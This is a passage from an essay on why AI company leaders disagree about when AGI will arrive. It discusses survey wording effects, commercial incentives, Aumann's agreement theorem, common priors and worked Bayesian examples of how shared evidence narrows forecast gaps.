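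If the smaller gap is more accurate, the argument from insider disagreement is much weaker in this case. By the generous estimate made earlier, a few months of private information on each side could account for a little over two years of disagreement. That is only about a third of a six-year gap, but it could be most or all of a gap of one to three years. So different evidence might explain most of the disagreement between Amodei and Hassabis in January, even if they had the same priors and interpreted evidence the same way.

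### How much wording changes the answer

The best measurement of wording effects comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; final journal version October 2025), which surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The survey assigned differently worded questions at random. Random groups of this size should have about the same knowledge and opinions on average, so differences in their answers probably come from the wording. The survey's dates are no longer useful as forecasts, because respondents thought AI was 22 years away from proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and three years later OpenAI published its 722 papers.

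In the survey, 1,714 researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 researchers forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% 69 years later, in 2116.

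These should be nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys too, and they don't know the cause. They suggest several possibilities:

- The question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the one about occupations didn't.
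- Before answering about all occupations, people had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Picturing particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
- People may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions said to think about feasibility and not adoption.

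The forecasts varied with the form of the question even when the definition stayed the same. Half the survey's respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group's forecasts and 17 years away in the second's.

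The difference in phrasing alone doubled the forecast time to AGI, even though the two groups had, on average, the same information and priors. Insiders have presumably thought about the question far more than a researcher filling in a survey, so I expect wording to affect them less.

They also forecast over much shorter horizons, so doubling a forecast of two or three years adds only two or three years. That would still be a large part of the remaining disagreement among them.

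### What definitions leave unexplained

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions drive some, but not all, of the disagreement about timelines. They make a strong case that definitions contribute. They list eight kinds of definition, from doing most economically valuable work to transforming the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people widely use it and when it visibly changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

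They also accidentally mix up definitions, which shows how easy it is to do. They say full automation of labor requires economic deployment, which the survey had told respondents to ignore. Elsewhere they define high-level machine intelligence as doing most professions as well as a typical human, a much easier standard that comes from a different survey.

Their case for "not all", which includes the earlier claim about colleagues, is weaker. The closest thing to evidence is a result they cite from a 2025 expert survey. One quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. It is fairly clear what counts as solving one of these problems, so differing definitions can't explain most of the gap. The gap is also large, since someone at 30% would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 to reach 81%.

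But nothing suggests that these experts had the same information or worked in the same organisations. The result supports the claim that people disagree about more than words. It doesn't show that they would still disagree if they shared their evidence, which the argument from insider disagreement also requires.

Fixing the target in advance would make insiders' forecasts comparable. Sarma and colleagues describe one proposal that divides human cognition into ten domains and gives each model an overall score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. Insiders could say when they expect a model to reach 95%, though they might reasonably object that this isn't what they mean by AGI.

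### Who gains from which date

A well-known theorem implies that honest people who share a prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. The insiders' disagreement could therefore mean that some of them aren't being honest, and they do have reasons not to be.

Predicting early dates helps companies raise money. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, writes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told him that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Early dates also attract talented staff, who would rather work on something historic than on small improvements to a chatbot. They should also raise share prices, which matters to Anthropic now that it has filed for a stock-market launch. Statements in share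 filings deserve somewhat less suspicion, since investors can sue if they are false.

Regulation could give companies a reason to forecast either an early or a late date. An early date makes new rules seem more urgent, which most companies would presumably dislike. But Kersting thinks some warnings are self-serving, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to run is also asking people to depend on that company. In October, Hassabis moved his date earlier while arguing that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." The new date makes his position on regulation harder to defend, which is a small reason to think the forecast is sincere.

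Forecasting a late date for AGI, or at least doubting the current method, helps anyone who is selling a different method. LeCun's company needs investors who believe that language models won't be enough. Academics who can't afford to train frontier models have a weaker form of the same interest. Barfield reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by a leading AI association thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

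People's statements therefore fit their interests fairly well, but that would also happen if everyone were sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them, in which case the belief came before the interest.

We can sometimes check whether a forecast is sincere by looking at what the person said before they had anything to gain from it. LeCun doubted language models while he was at Meta, where the view made him unpopular. According to Frontier Voices, Shane Legg has given AGI a 50% chance by 2028 ever since 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. Commercial interest doesn't explain either view well, although it may have made both men slower to change their minds.

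Insincerity also comes in degrees. Outright lying is probably rare, but an executive can sound optimistic without lying. The person with the invented forecast above could tell investors "as early as 2027" and a worried regulator "even odds by 2030", and both statements would be true. Insiders may also be sincere but biased. Narayanan and colleagues think that they live in a bubble and believe the hype they sell.

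### Sutskever's change of message

Narayanan and colleagues' main example of a forecast that follows the speaker's interests is Sutskever's turn away from scaling after he left OpenAI for a company with much less money. They add that he presented the shortage of training data as a revelation when people had been pointing it out for years.

But OpenAI was secretly developing o1 during his last months there, so he may well have seen that teaching a model to reason at length could achieve things that a bigger model alone could not. He has also given reasons that anyone can assess. In Frontier Voices' summary, he argues that models do well on tests but generalise badly, like a student who has memorised 10,000 competitive programming problems and can't design real software. And he may have founded a small company because he already thought that ideas mattered more than computing power, in which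 case he held the belief before he had an interest in promoting it.

Later events don't settle it. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Fried, so scale evidently still mattered in 2026. But the company also added new methods, including using other models to help supervise the training. Sutskever, who said in 2024 that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", could therefore claim to have been right.

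An outsider can judge what the founder's statement shows about scaling without working out his motives. The outsider only needs to estimate how likely the founder was to make the statement if his private evidence supported it, and how likely if it didn't. Suppose that, as the founder of a small AI company, he would have declared the age of scaling over with 90% probability in the first case and 80% in the second. The Bayes factor is then 90/80, or about 1.1, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that his evidence supported the statement should move to 53%.

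A senior manager at a company that has just spent billions on scaling might have a 30% chance of admitting that scaling had stalled if it had, and a 3% chance if it hadn't. The Bayes factor would be 10, and the same listener should go from 50% to 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the 2024 news reports of trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were better evidence than Sutskever's announcement. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that those companies found it easier to admit problems once o1 had given them something else to promote. If so, their earlier confidence was a poor guide to what they knew.

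A Bayes factor of 1.1 is also no reason to believe the opposite. If Sutskever would have said much the same thing whatever he had seen, his statement is hardly evidence that scaling was over, and it isn't evidence that scaling was fine either. People often notice that a chief executive profits from predicting an early date and wrongly conclude that AGI must be far away. The right response is to ignore the statement and keep one's earlier view.

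If Amodei and LeCun would both have said what they said regardless of the evidence, their disagreement isn't evidence about the value of Anthropic's or Meta's private results, which might be worthless or decisive.

### What costly actions can add

Insiders risk little by giving a date, so one might look instead at what their companies do. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an implicit forecast. By 2025, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, far more than anyone spent in earlier AI booms. Companies rarely spend that much on something they privately consider unrealistic.

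Spending is much less useful for working out when a company expects AGI. Suppose a data center costs $100 billion and would bring in $1 trillion if AGI arrived within five years, and nothing otherwise. It is worth building if the chance of AGI by then is more than 10%, so a company that puts the chance at 15% and one that puts it at 85% would both build it. Data centers also earn money from ordinary AI products, so building one could be worthwhile at an even lower chance of AGI.

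Sarma and colleagues mention other problems. Companies may invest because they fear falling behind a rival, whatever they think of the date. The biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts aren't independent evidence. Spending also reflects only the views of whoever controls the budget. Meta put tens of billions of dollars into data centers while its chief AI scientist thought language models were a dead end.

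Costly actions are more informative when they concern something specific that the company has already measured. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. A delay costs money and gives competitors time to catch up, so it is good evidence that OpenAI took its results seriously. We can learn a lot from the delay about what OpenAI thought Astra could do to a computer network in the summer of 2026, but very little about when any model will pass the Einstein test.

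## Why openly known disagreement cannot rest on private information alone

Amodei and Hassabis have different private information, so they aren't equally informed in the sense premise (1) requires. But each knows what the other forecasts, and a forecast is evidence about what the forecaster has seen. If Hassabis trusts Amodei's judgment and hears him predict powerful AI within two years, he should suspect that Anthropic's internal results look good, even if he never sees them. Combined with a theorem from 1976, this observation gives a version of the argument that doesn't require equal access to information.

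### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if their evidence is completely different and neither reveals any of it. The theorem assumes that both update by Bayes' rule, as Ann and Ben did with the car battery.

"Prior" has a stricter meaning here than in that example. It means what a person would believe before learning anything, including how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. Two people with the same prior would therefore interpret any evidence the same way. Ben started at 10% because he remembered replacing the battery, which in Aumann's sense is information that Ann lacked. If he had told her "10%", she should have wondered what he knew.

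Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann wrote that two people's estimates become common knowledge if they tell each other the estimates and trust each other. Estimates aren't common knowledge just because each person knows the other's. He illustrated this with an abstract example of four equally likely possibilities, which also works with cards.

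Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Erin and Felix each estimate the chance that it is the 1 or the 4. Erin learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Felix learns only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules. The card is the 1.

Erin's estimate is 1/2. Felix has ruled out the 4, so his is 1/3. Erin can work out his estimate because she also knows that the card isn't the 4, and he can work out hers because it would be 1/2 for either pair. So they know each other's estimates and still disagree. But Felix can't tell whether Erin knows his estimate, because he thinks the card could be the 3, and then she wouldn't have ruled out the 4. The two estimates are therefore not common knowledge.

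When they talk, Felix says "a third", which Erin expected, and she repeats "a half". Felix learns from her answer even though it hasn't changed. If the card had been the 3, his announcement would have ruled out the 4 for her, and she would have dropped to zero. So he concludes that the card is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2.

The proof of the theorem is short. Let C be the set of possibilities that remain open given only what is common knowledge. Erin's possible private evidence divides C into pieces C₁, C₂ and so on. Her estimate for the event A is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, x, in every piece:

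P(A and Cⱼ) = x × P(Cⱼ) for every j

Adding up the pieces gives P(A and C) = x × P(C), so x is also the estimate of someone who has the shared prior and knows only C. Applying the same steps to Felix's possible evidence shows that this person's estimate is also y, Felix's number. This person has only one estimate, so x = y.

### Rivals with opposite secrets

Suppose Erin and Felix now run rival AI companies, and both start with a 50% probability that AGI will arrive by 2030. Each company runs a secret test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Erin's result favours AGI by 2030, with a Bayes factor of 80/20, or 4, so her probability rises to 80%. Felix's result points the other way, with a Bayes factor of 1/4, so his falls to 20%.

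Erin and Felix tell each other their estimates but not what their tests involved. Erin knows that Felix also started at 50% and ran a separate test, so she can work back from his 20% to a Bayes factor of 1/4. Her odds become 1 × 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is 50%. Felix does the same calculation and also returns to 50%.

Erin and Felix are combining their evidence here, not splitting the difference. If both tests had favoured AGI by 2030, each would have come to the meeting at 80% and left at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both had been at 80% because they had heard about the same test, they should have stayed there. So each needs to know how the other formed their opinion, as well as what it is.

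Real lab heads know much less than this about each other's evidence. Aumann discusses a similar problem with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If two people announce 2/3 and 1/3 without knowing how many tosses the other saw, both should revise, but their new estimates may still differ. They then have to announce those estimates and revise again. Aumann's result implies that this continues until the estimates match.

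### How long agreement should take

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with a common prior will always reach agreement if they keep telling each other their estimates, provided that each has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence. For any number of steps, one can construct a case where both people repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last step, when they agree. They can also settle on a different estimate from the one they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. Almost always, though, a single exchange is enough for both to reach the estimate they would have reached with all the evidence. Roughly speaking, this is because different bodies of evidence nearly always lead to slightly different probabilities, so each person can infer the other's evidence from the exact number.

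*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson 2005) shows that two people need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Getting within 25 percentage points with 75% probability takes at most 64 messages, and getting within 10 points with 90% probability takes at most 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much the two people know. AI executives don't announce exact numbers, but people can also get close to agreement with messages as crude as "high", "medium" and "low", although the proven limit for such messages is much larger.

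This is because, as long as the two disagree by more than ε, each announcement tends to move the listener's estimate by about that much, in a direction nobody could have predicted. An estimate that moves unpredictably between 0 and 1 in steps of ε reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps, and at that point the two agree. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends results of this kind to people who neither share a prior nor reason as perfect Bayesians. The two may still agree on a wrong answer, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists it as an open question when the agreed estimate is also approximately correct.

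Amodei and Hassabis have compared forecasts in public only a handful of times, so Aaronson's limit doesn't show that they should have converged by now. Their companies also keep producing new results, and Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, points out that new private information can stop such exchanges from converging at all.

He therefore proved a result that holds at any point in a conversation, even while new information is arriving. If two people have a common prior, neither can tell the other in which direction the other will later disagree with them. Suppose Amodei tells Hassabis, "A year from now, you will still expect AGI later than I do today." If Hassabis had the same prior and trusted him, he would correct his forecast in response, so Amodei couldn't go on believing his own prediction.

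Aaronson illustrates how strange this is with two people discussing whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5% and Alice says 90%. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 15%.

People who disagree about AI don't behave like this. Amodei gave an earlier date than Hassabis in 2025 and again in January 2026, and anyone who had followed the two men could have guessed that he would. LeCun is an even clearer case, because he has doubted language models for years and surely nobody expected Anthropic's next optimistic forecast to make him, on average, fully agree with it. The predictable direction of these disagreements is better evidence than their mere existence that private information alone doesn't explain them.

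Even a transcript of every public forecast by AI executives wouldn't strictly prove that their priors differ. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation between people with a common prior. The only exception is when one person claims complete certainty and the next estimate differs. For example, two people could take turns saying 75%, 25%, 75%, 25% before both settling on 75%. But such prolonged disagreements require very specially arranged evidence, so they are a poor explanation for a pattern as common as disagreement about AI.

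A more radical objection is that Bayesian updating is the wrong standard. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts that predictable polarization is irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions, but rejects those assumptions and argues that such polarization can be rational.

### People who make mistakes

Aumann's premises are unrealistic, but researchers have relaxed most of them without losing the result. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews this work. For example, people needn't know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge that John's estimate of a car's age is at least as high as Mary's, their estimates must be equal. This matters for AI forecasts because executives mostly give vague ranges, yet everyone can tell whose date is earlier. People also needn't be completely sure that they understood each other, since if they are nearly sure, their estimates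 must be nearly equal.

Cowen and Hanson also allow for biased people, as long as each has a rational core that treats impressions and hunches as data and corrects for their bias. They compare this core to a chief executive who receives reports from irrational employees but decides what the company will officially say.

Aumann thought that systematic biases in how people judge probabilities might explain why people who respect each other still disagree. For example, Felix could think that Erin is clever and honest but gets carried away by impressive demonstrations, and he might then discount her 80%.

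*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson 2003) considers people who share a prior and want to reason as perfect Bayesians, but can't do all the necessary calculations. It shows that if they agree that their estimates meet some simple consistency conditions, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This average covers every way the world might be, so its value is the same whatever the world is actually like. No secret about an AI model could help anyone work it out, just as no such secret could help anyone work out the thousandth digit of pi.

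So if Erin and Felix keep disagreeing about AGI because each thinks the other is making mistakes, their secrets can't be the underlying cause. People judge how error-prone someone is partly from that person's track record, which is information about the world, but Erin and Felix can both look at the track records, and each should treat the other's opinion of them as evidence too.

Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that they mainly result from people breaking standards of rationality that they hold others to. They argue that people tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People readily criticize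 such self-flattery in others, so they violate their own standard when it causes them to disagree. Even academics who accept the theory go on disagreeing, including with one another.

Cowen and Hanson's account is plausible for many arguments, but these surveys show only that people overrate themselves, not that overrating keeps any particular dispute going. At Davos, Amodei allowed that Hassabis might be right, and both men gave reasons unrelated to who was the better forecaster. LeCun's description of Meta's new team as "completely LLM-pilled" fits the account better.

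### Doubts about each other's priors

Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that Aumann's proof needs more common knowledge than his statement of the theorem suggests. It must also be common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share
- that both update by Bayes' rule
- that if either of them knows something, they know that they know it
- that they update only on things that are true.

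All of these can be true without being common knowledge. Lederman shows that weakening any one of the four common-knowledge assumptions can allow people with the same prior to agree to disagree.

Erin and Felix can illustrate the problem with the shared prior. Both started at 50%, but suppose Erin isn't sure that Felix did. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is naturally sceptical, started at 20% and has seen no useful evidence. How much should his estimate of 20% move her?

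If AGI is coming by 2030, there is a 60% chance that Felix says "20%". A born sceptic would certainly say it, and anyone else would say it only if his test were wrong, which happens 20% of the time, so the average is 60%. If AGI isn't coming by then, the chance that he says it is 90%. The Bayes factor is therefore 60/90, or 2/3, and Erin's odds fall from 4 to about 2.7, or a probability of 73%. If Felix likewise suspects that Erin is a born optimist who started at 80%, his estimate rises only from 20% to 27%.

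More talk won't bring Erin and Felix closer to agreement. A born optimist who heard Felix's estimate would also have gone from 80% to 73%, so Felix learns nothing from Erin's new estimate, and Erin learns nothing from Felix's. They remain 46 points apart, although they have the same prior and neither has made a mistake.

| How likely each thinks it is that the other started with a different prior and has no evidence | Erin's estimate after they talk | Felix's estimate after they talk |
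|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 54% | 46% |
| 50% | 73% | 27% |

Cowen and Hanson would reply that small doubts allow only small disagreements, as the middle row shows. Erin and Felix could also remove the doubt by showing each other their test results. Lederman's examples, scientists and jurors, can usually do that. The heads of rival companies often can't, so they may have to guess whether a competitor's forecast reflects evidence or temperament. Lederman's objection is therefore stronger for AI insiders than for most people.

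The disagreement in the bottom row also wouldn't exist without the secret tests. Private information can keep an open disagreement going if it is combined with serious doubt about what the other person believed at the start.

### Whether rational people must share a prior

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to people whose priors differ, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether such people can be rational. The economist John Harsanyi held that they can't, because people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other still disagree heartily.

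In a passage that Lederman quotes, the economist Stephen Morris argued that common priors would make public disagreement impossible, even between people with different information, yet apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time. Morris (1995) also asked why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. Another economist, Faruk Gul, was also unpersuaded by Aumann's defence of common priors. Part of the difficulty is that such a prior is usually hypothetical, because nobody can remember what they believed before they knew anything.

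Lederman's examples weaken Morris's argument, since they show that people with a common prior can disagree in public after all. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives a positive argument for common priors. He asks what a rational person should believe about where their prior came from. To do this, he imagines a stage at which people don't yet know which priors they will get, and calls their beliefs at that stage pre-priors. If qᵢ is person i's pre-prior, and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that everyone ends up with, he requires that for any event E:

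qᵢ(E given p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

In words, once person i learns who has which prior, the pre-prior must assign E the same probability as person i's own prior does. Because only that person's prior appears on the right-hand side, each person must believe that their own prior is linked to the truth about E and that, once they know it, everyone else's priors add no further information.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was just as likely to have swapped their priors. Each has to think that he would have favored a finite universe only if a finite universe was more likely, and that his colleague's prior has no such connection with the facts.

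This is hard to reconcile with how people actually come to differ. If there is a gene for optimism, one sibling may inherit it and another may not, regardless of whether optimism is justified. Someone who expects AGI early only because they are optimistic by temperament would have to believe that their temperament arose in some special way that made it depend on how hard AGI is to build. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a later blog post, Hanson compares this to learning that someone has just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, a change you would probably want to undo.

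Aaronson, however, thinks the common prior is a misguided idealization, partly because a person's prior is a large part of what makes them that person. Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior, but he thinks that is very different from adopting the belief. He thinks there may be more than one rational prior, though not that all priors are equally rational. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* takes a position in between. It seems reasonable to average beliefs with someone if the difference is due only to genetic chance, but not to average values, and the line between the two is blurred.

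Hanson's argument seems strong against someone who admits that their prior is an accident and keeps it anyway. But it is about what rational people should believe, while the argument from insider disagreement is about why actual people disagree. Even if Hanson is right that insiders with different priors are being unreasonable, those priors can still explain why they disagree.

### What follows for AI insiders

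The theorem and its extensions make it very unlikely that AI insiders go on disagreeing only because they have different private information. If that were the only difference between them, each would treat the others' forecasts as evidence, and nobody could predict who would still be more sceptical next year. Other possible explanations are that they have different priors, which in Aumann's sense includes interpreting evidence differently, that they are making mistakes, that they mean different things by AGI, or that they doubt each other's honesty, competence or starting point.

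This makes some cases of disagreement more useful than they seemed. LeCun was distant from Meta's language models, but he knew that Zuckerberg, who could see them, was betting heavily on them. If LeCun had thought that Zuckerberg was a good judge of the question and shared his prior, the bet should have changed his view a lot, even if he had never used the models himself.

Without the assumption of equal access, the argument depends on trust. Each insider has to take the others' forecasts as sincere and competent, but every company gains more from some predicted dates than from others. If insiders dismiss each other's forecasts as sales talk, they can keep disagreeing no matter how good their private information is.

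Suppose Erin's private evidence had a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of AGI by 2030, and Felix's had a Bayes factor of 1/10. If both started at 50%, Erin would end up at 99.9% and Felix at 9%. If neither believed what the other said, they would keep these estimates, although anyone who had all the evidence would be at 99%.

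## How far shared evidence should narrow a disagreement

Suppose two insiders at the same company have read the same internal results and agree about how strongly those results point to AGI. They differ only in what they believed beforehand. According to premise (3), these two would agree if the results settled the question, which is true more or less by definition. But strong evidence can still leave a wide gap between people who started far apart, so if the two still disagree, it doesn't follow that the results were weak.

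### A yes-or-no question

Gina thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and Hal thinks there is a 5% chance. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 19, so hers are 76 times his. A shared Bayes factor multiplies both by the same number, which means that hers will still be 76 times his whatever they see. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

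Gina and Hal therefore always move the same distance on the log-odds scale, so the gap between them on that scale never closes. The gap in percentage points eventually closes, but only because a fixed log-odds gap covers fewer percentage points near 0% and 100%.

| Bayes factor of the shared evidence | Gina | Hal |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 34% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 84% |
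| 1,000 | 99.98% | 98% |
| 1/10 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 1/100 | 4% | 0.05% |

A factor of 2 widens the gap between Hal and Gina from 75 percentage points to 79. A factor of 10 makes Hal almost seven times as confident as he was, but he would still bet against AGI by 2030, while Gina would bet heavily on it. With a factor of 100, Hal expects AGI by 2030, but he still thinks there is a 16% chance that it won't arrive by then, which is about 64 times the chance Gina gives.

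Gina and Hal would need evidence with a factor of about 170 in favour of AGI by 2030, or about 1/36 against it, to come within 10 points of each other. The evidence against can be weaker because Gina started closer to 50% than Hal did. Eight independent results with a factor of 2 each would be more than enough, since their combined factor would be 256. But results from one company are rarely independent. For example, two test scores from the same model mostly measure the same thing.

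Whether evidence settles a question also depends on what people believed before they saw it. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 would take someone from 50% to 99%, but would take someone who started at 0.1% to only 9%. The same internal results could therefore settle the question at a company where everyone began with similar views and leave it open at one where starting views varied more.

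Differences in starting probabilities weaken the case against strong internal evidence at Anthropic. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 16 would raise an outsider's probability of an early date from 6% to the company's apparent 50%, but a colleague of Amodei's who began at 1% would reach only 14%. His colleagues' disagreement with him therefore counts against evidence that strong only to the extent that their starting probabilities were close to the outsider's.

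### Who expects to be proved right

When two people interpret evidence the same way, it always moves them in the same direction, and the more optimistic one remains more optimistic. A particular result can widen the gap between them, but Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that both people should expect the gap to narrow on average, and that each should expect the other to move towards them.

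Suppose Gina, who starts at 80%, and Hal, who starts at 5%, are waiting for an internal test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. A good result would take Gina to 97% and Hal to 32%, and a bad one would take them to 31% and 0.6%. Gina thinks a good result has a 74% chance, so she expects Hal to rise to 24% on average. Hal thinks it has a 14% chance, so he expects Gina to fall to 40% on average.

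If Gina and Hal shared a prior, she would have to expect his estimate to move, on average, all the way to hers. Here she expects it to move only about a quarter of the way, even though both will see the result. This is much closer to how people who disagree about AI behave. They tend to think the next model will weaken the other side's case somewhat, but they don't expect the other side to fully agree with them.

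### A question about dates

Insiders mostly give years, not probabilities, and shared evidence affects years differently. Suppose that Ivy and Jack each have a bell-shaped prior for the year AGI arrives. Ivy's centres on 2030 and Jack's on 2050, both with a standard deviation of 10 years, which is roughly how far off each expects to be. They then see the same signal, meaning a noisy estimate of the arrival year. It might be an internal trend that reaches human level in 2032 if one extends it. Each person's new central year is a weighted average:

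posterior mean = (1 − w) × prior mean + w × signal

w = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the signal is typically off by 5 years, w is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8, so both people give the signal four times as much weight as their own prior.

| Typical error of the signal | w | Ivy | Jack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal yet | 0 | 2030 | 2050 | 20 years |
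| 20 years | 0.2 | 2030.4 | 2046.4 | 16 years |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 2031 | 2041 | 10 years |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 2031.6 | 2035.6 | 4 years |

The new gap is (1 − w) times the old one, whichever year the signal points to, because that year adds the same amount to both people's new estimates and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A signal at 2060 would narrow the gap exactly as much as one at 2032, though it would leave both people with much later dates.

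In this model w also measures how much each person learns, because it is the share of their variance that the signal removes. If Ivy and Jack learn a lot from the same evidence, their dates must therefore move much closer together, which makes premise (3) look more useful for dates than for yes-or-no questions. But they still wouldn't quite agree after the signal with a 5-year error. Their dates would be four years apart, and Ivy would give a 78% chance that AGI arrives before 2035 while Jack would give 45%.

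The result also depends on Ivy and Jack starting out equally unsure. If Jack's standard deviation had been 5 years, he would have given the better signal a weight of only 0.5 and moved to 2041, more than nine years after Ivy's estimate. A bell curve also can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive, or the long tail of late dates that most forecasts have.

### Working backwards from the gap

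The formula can also run in reverse. If an outsider knows how far apart two people were before and after they saw the same evidence, then

w = 1 − (gap after / gap before)

If a gap falls from 20 years to 4, w is 0.8. In principle, an outsider could measure the strength of a company's private evidence this way without seeing it.

In practice, an outsider rarely knows how far apart insiders were before they saw the shared evidence. Suppose two colleagues at an AI company now have forecasts two years apart. They may have started 10 years apart and seen evidence with a w of 0.8, or started two and a half years apart and seen evidence with a w of 0.2. Most insiders start giving public forecasts after they have seen private results, and few people remember accurately what they used to think. The gap may also have been small from the beginning, as it may have been at Anthropic, if the company hired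 people who shared its outlook.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, is a partial exception. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he wrote down a median of 2029 in August 2021 and still held it when he joined the company in early 2022. But measuring whether a gap narrowed would also require a colleague who had recorded a forecast beforehand and then saw the same evidence he did. His recorded median changed most before he joined, moving from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, although he was answering slightly different questions each time.

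Both gaps are known for Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who now forecast together at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside the companies. They use the same model and discuss the same evidence, but each sets the model's parameters separately. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their median dates for an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful for writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The gap between them shrank from about two and a quarter years to two, which gives a w of roughly 0.1. Because the dates are approximate, w could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3.

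A w of 0.1 suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland learned very little, yet both moved their dates by more than a year in three months. A signal with so little weight could have moved them that far only if it pointed to a year before 2020, which is absurd. The formula fails here because the new evidence wasn't an estimate of the arrival year. Much of it was about how fast AI was improving. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, measured that length doubling faster than the two had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

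The change in the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's views shows how far the evidence settled their disagreement, but it badly understates how much they learned from it. Similarly, two passengers who disagree about how far away a town is may both learn that the car is going faster than they thought. They will both expect to arrive earlier, but they will still disagree about the distance.

In *a visualization of changing agi timelines*, every forecaster who revised a timeline between January and April 2026 made it earlier. In a later update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters still adjusted the output of their shared model in different directions. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, while Kokotajlo moved his a month earlier.

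### When opinions merge

With enough shared evidence, even very different priors should stop mattering. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classical version of this claim in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Then each should be certain that their forecasts will eventually merge, so that the largest difference between their probabilities for any statement about the stream's future shrinks to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums this up by saying that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree, given enough common data.

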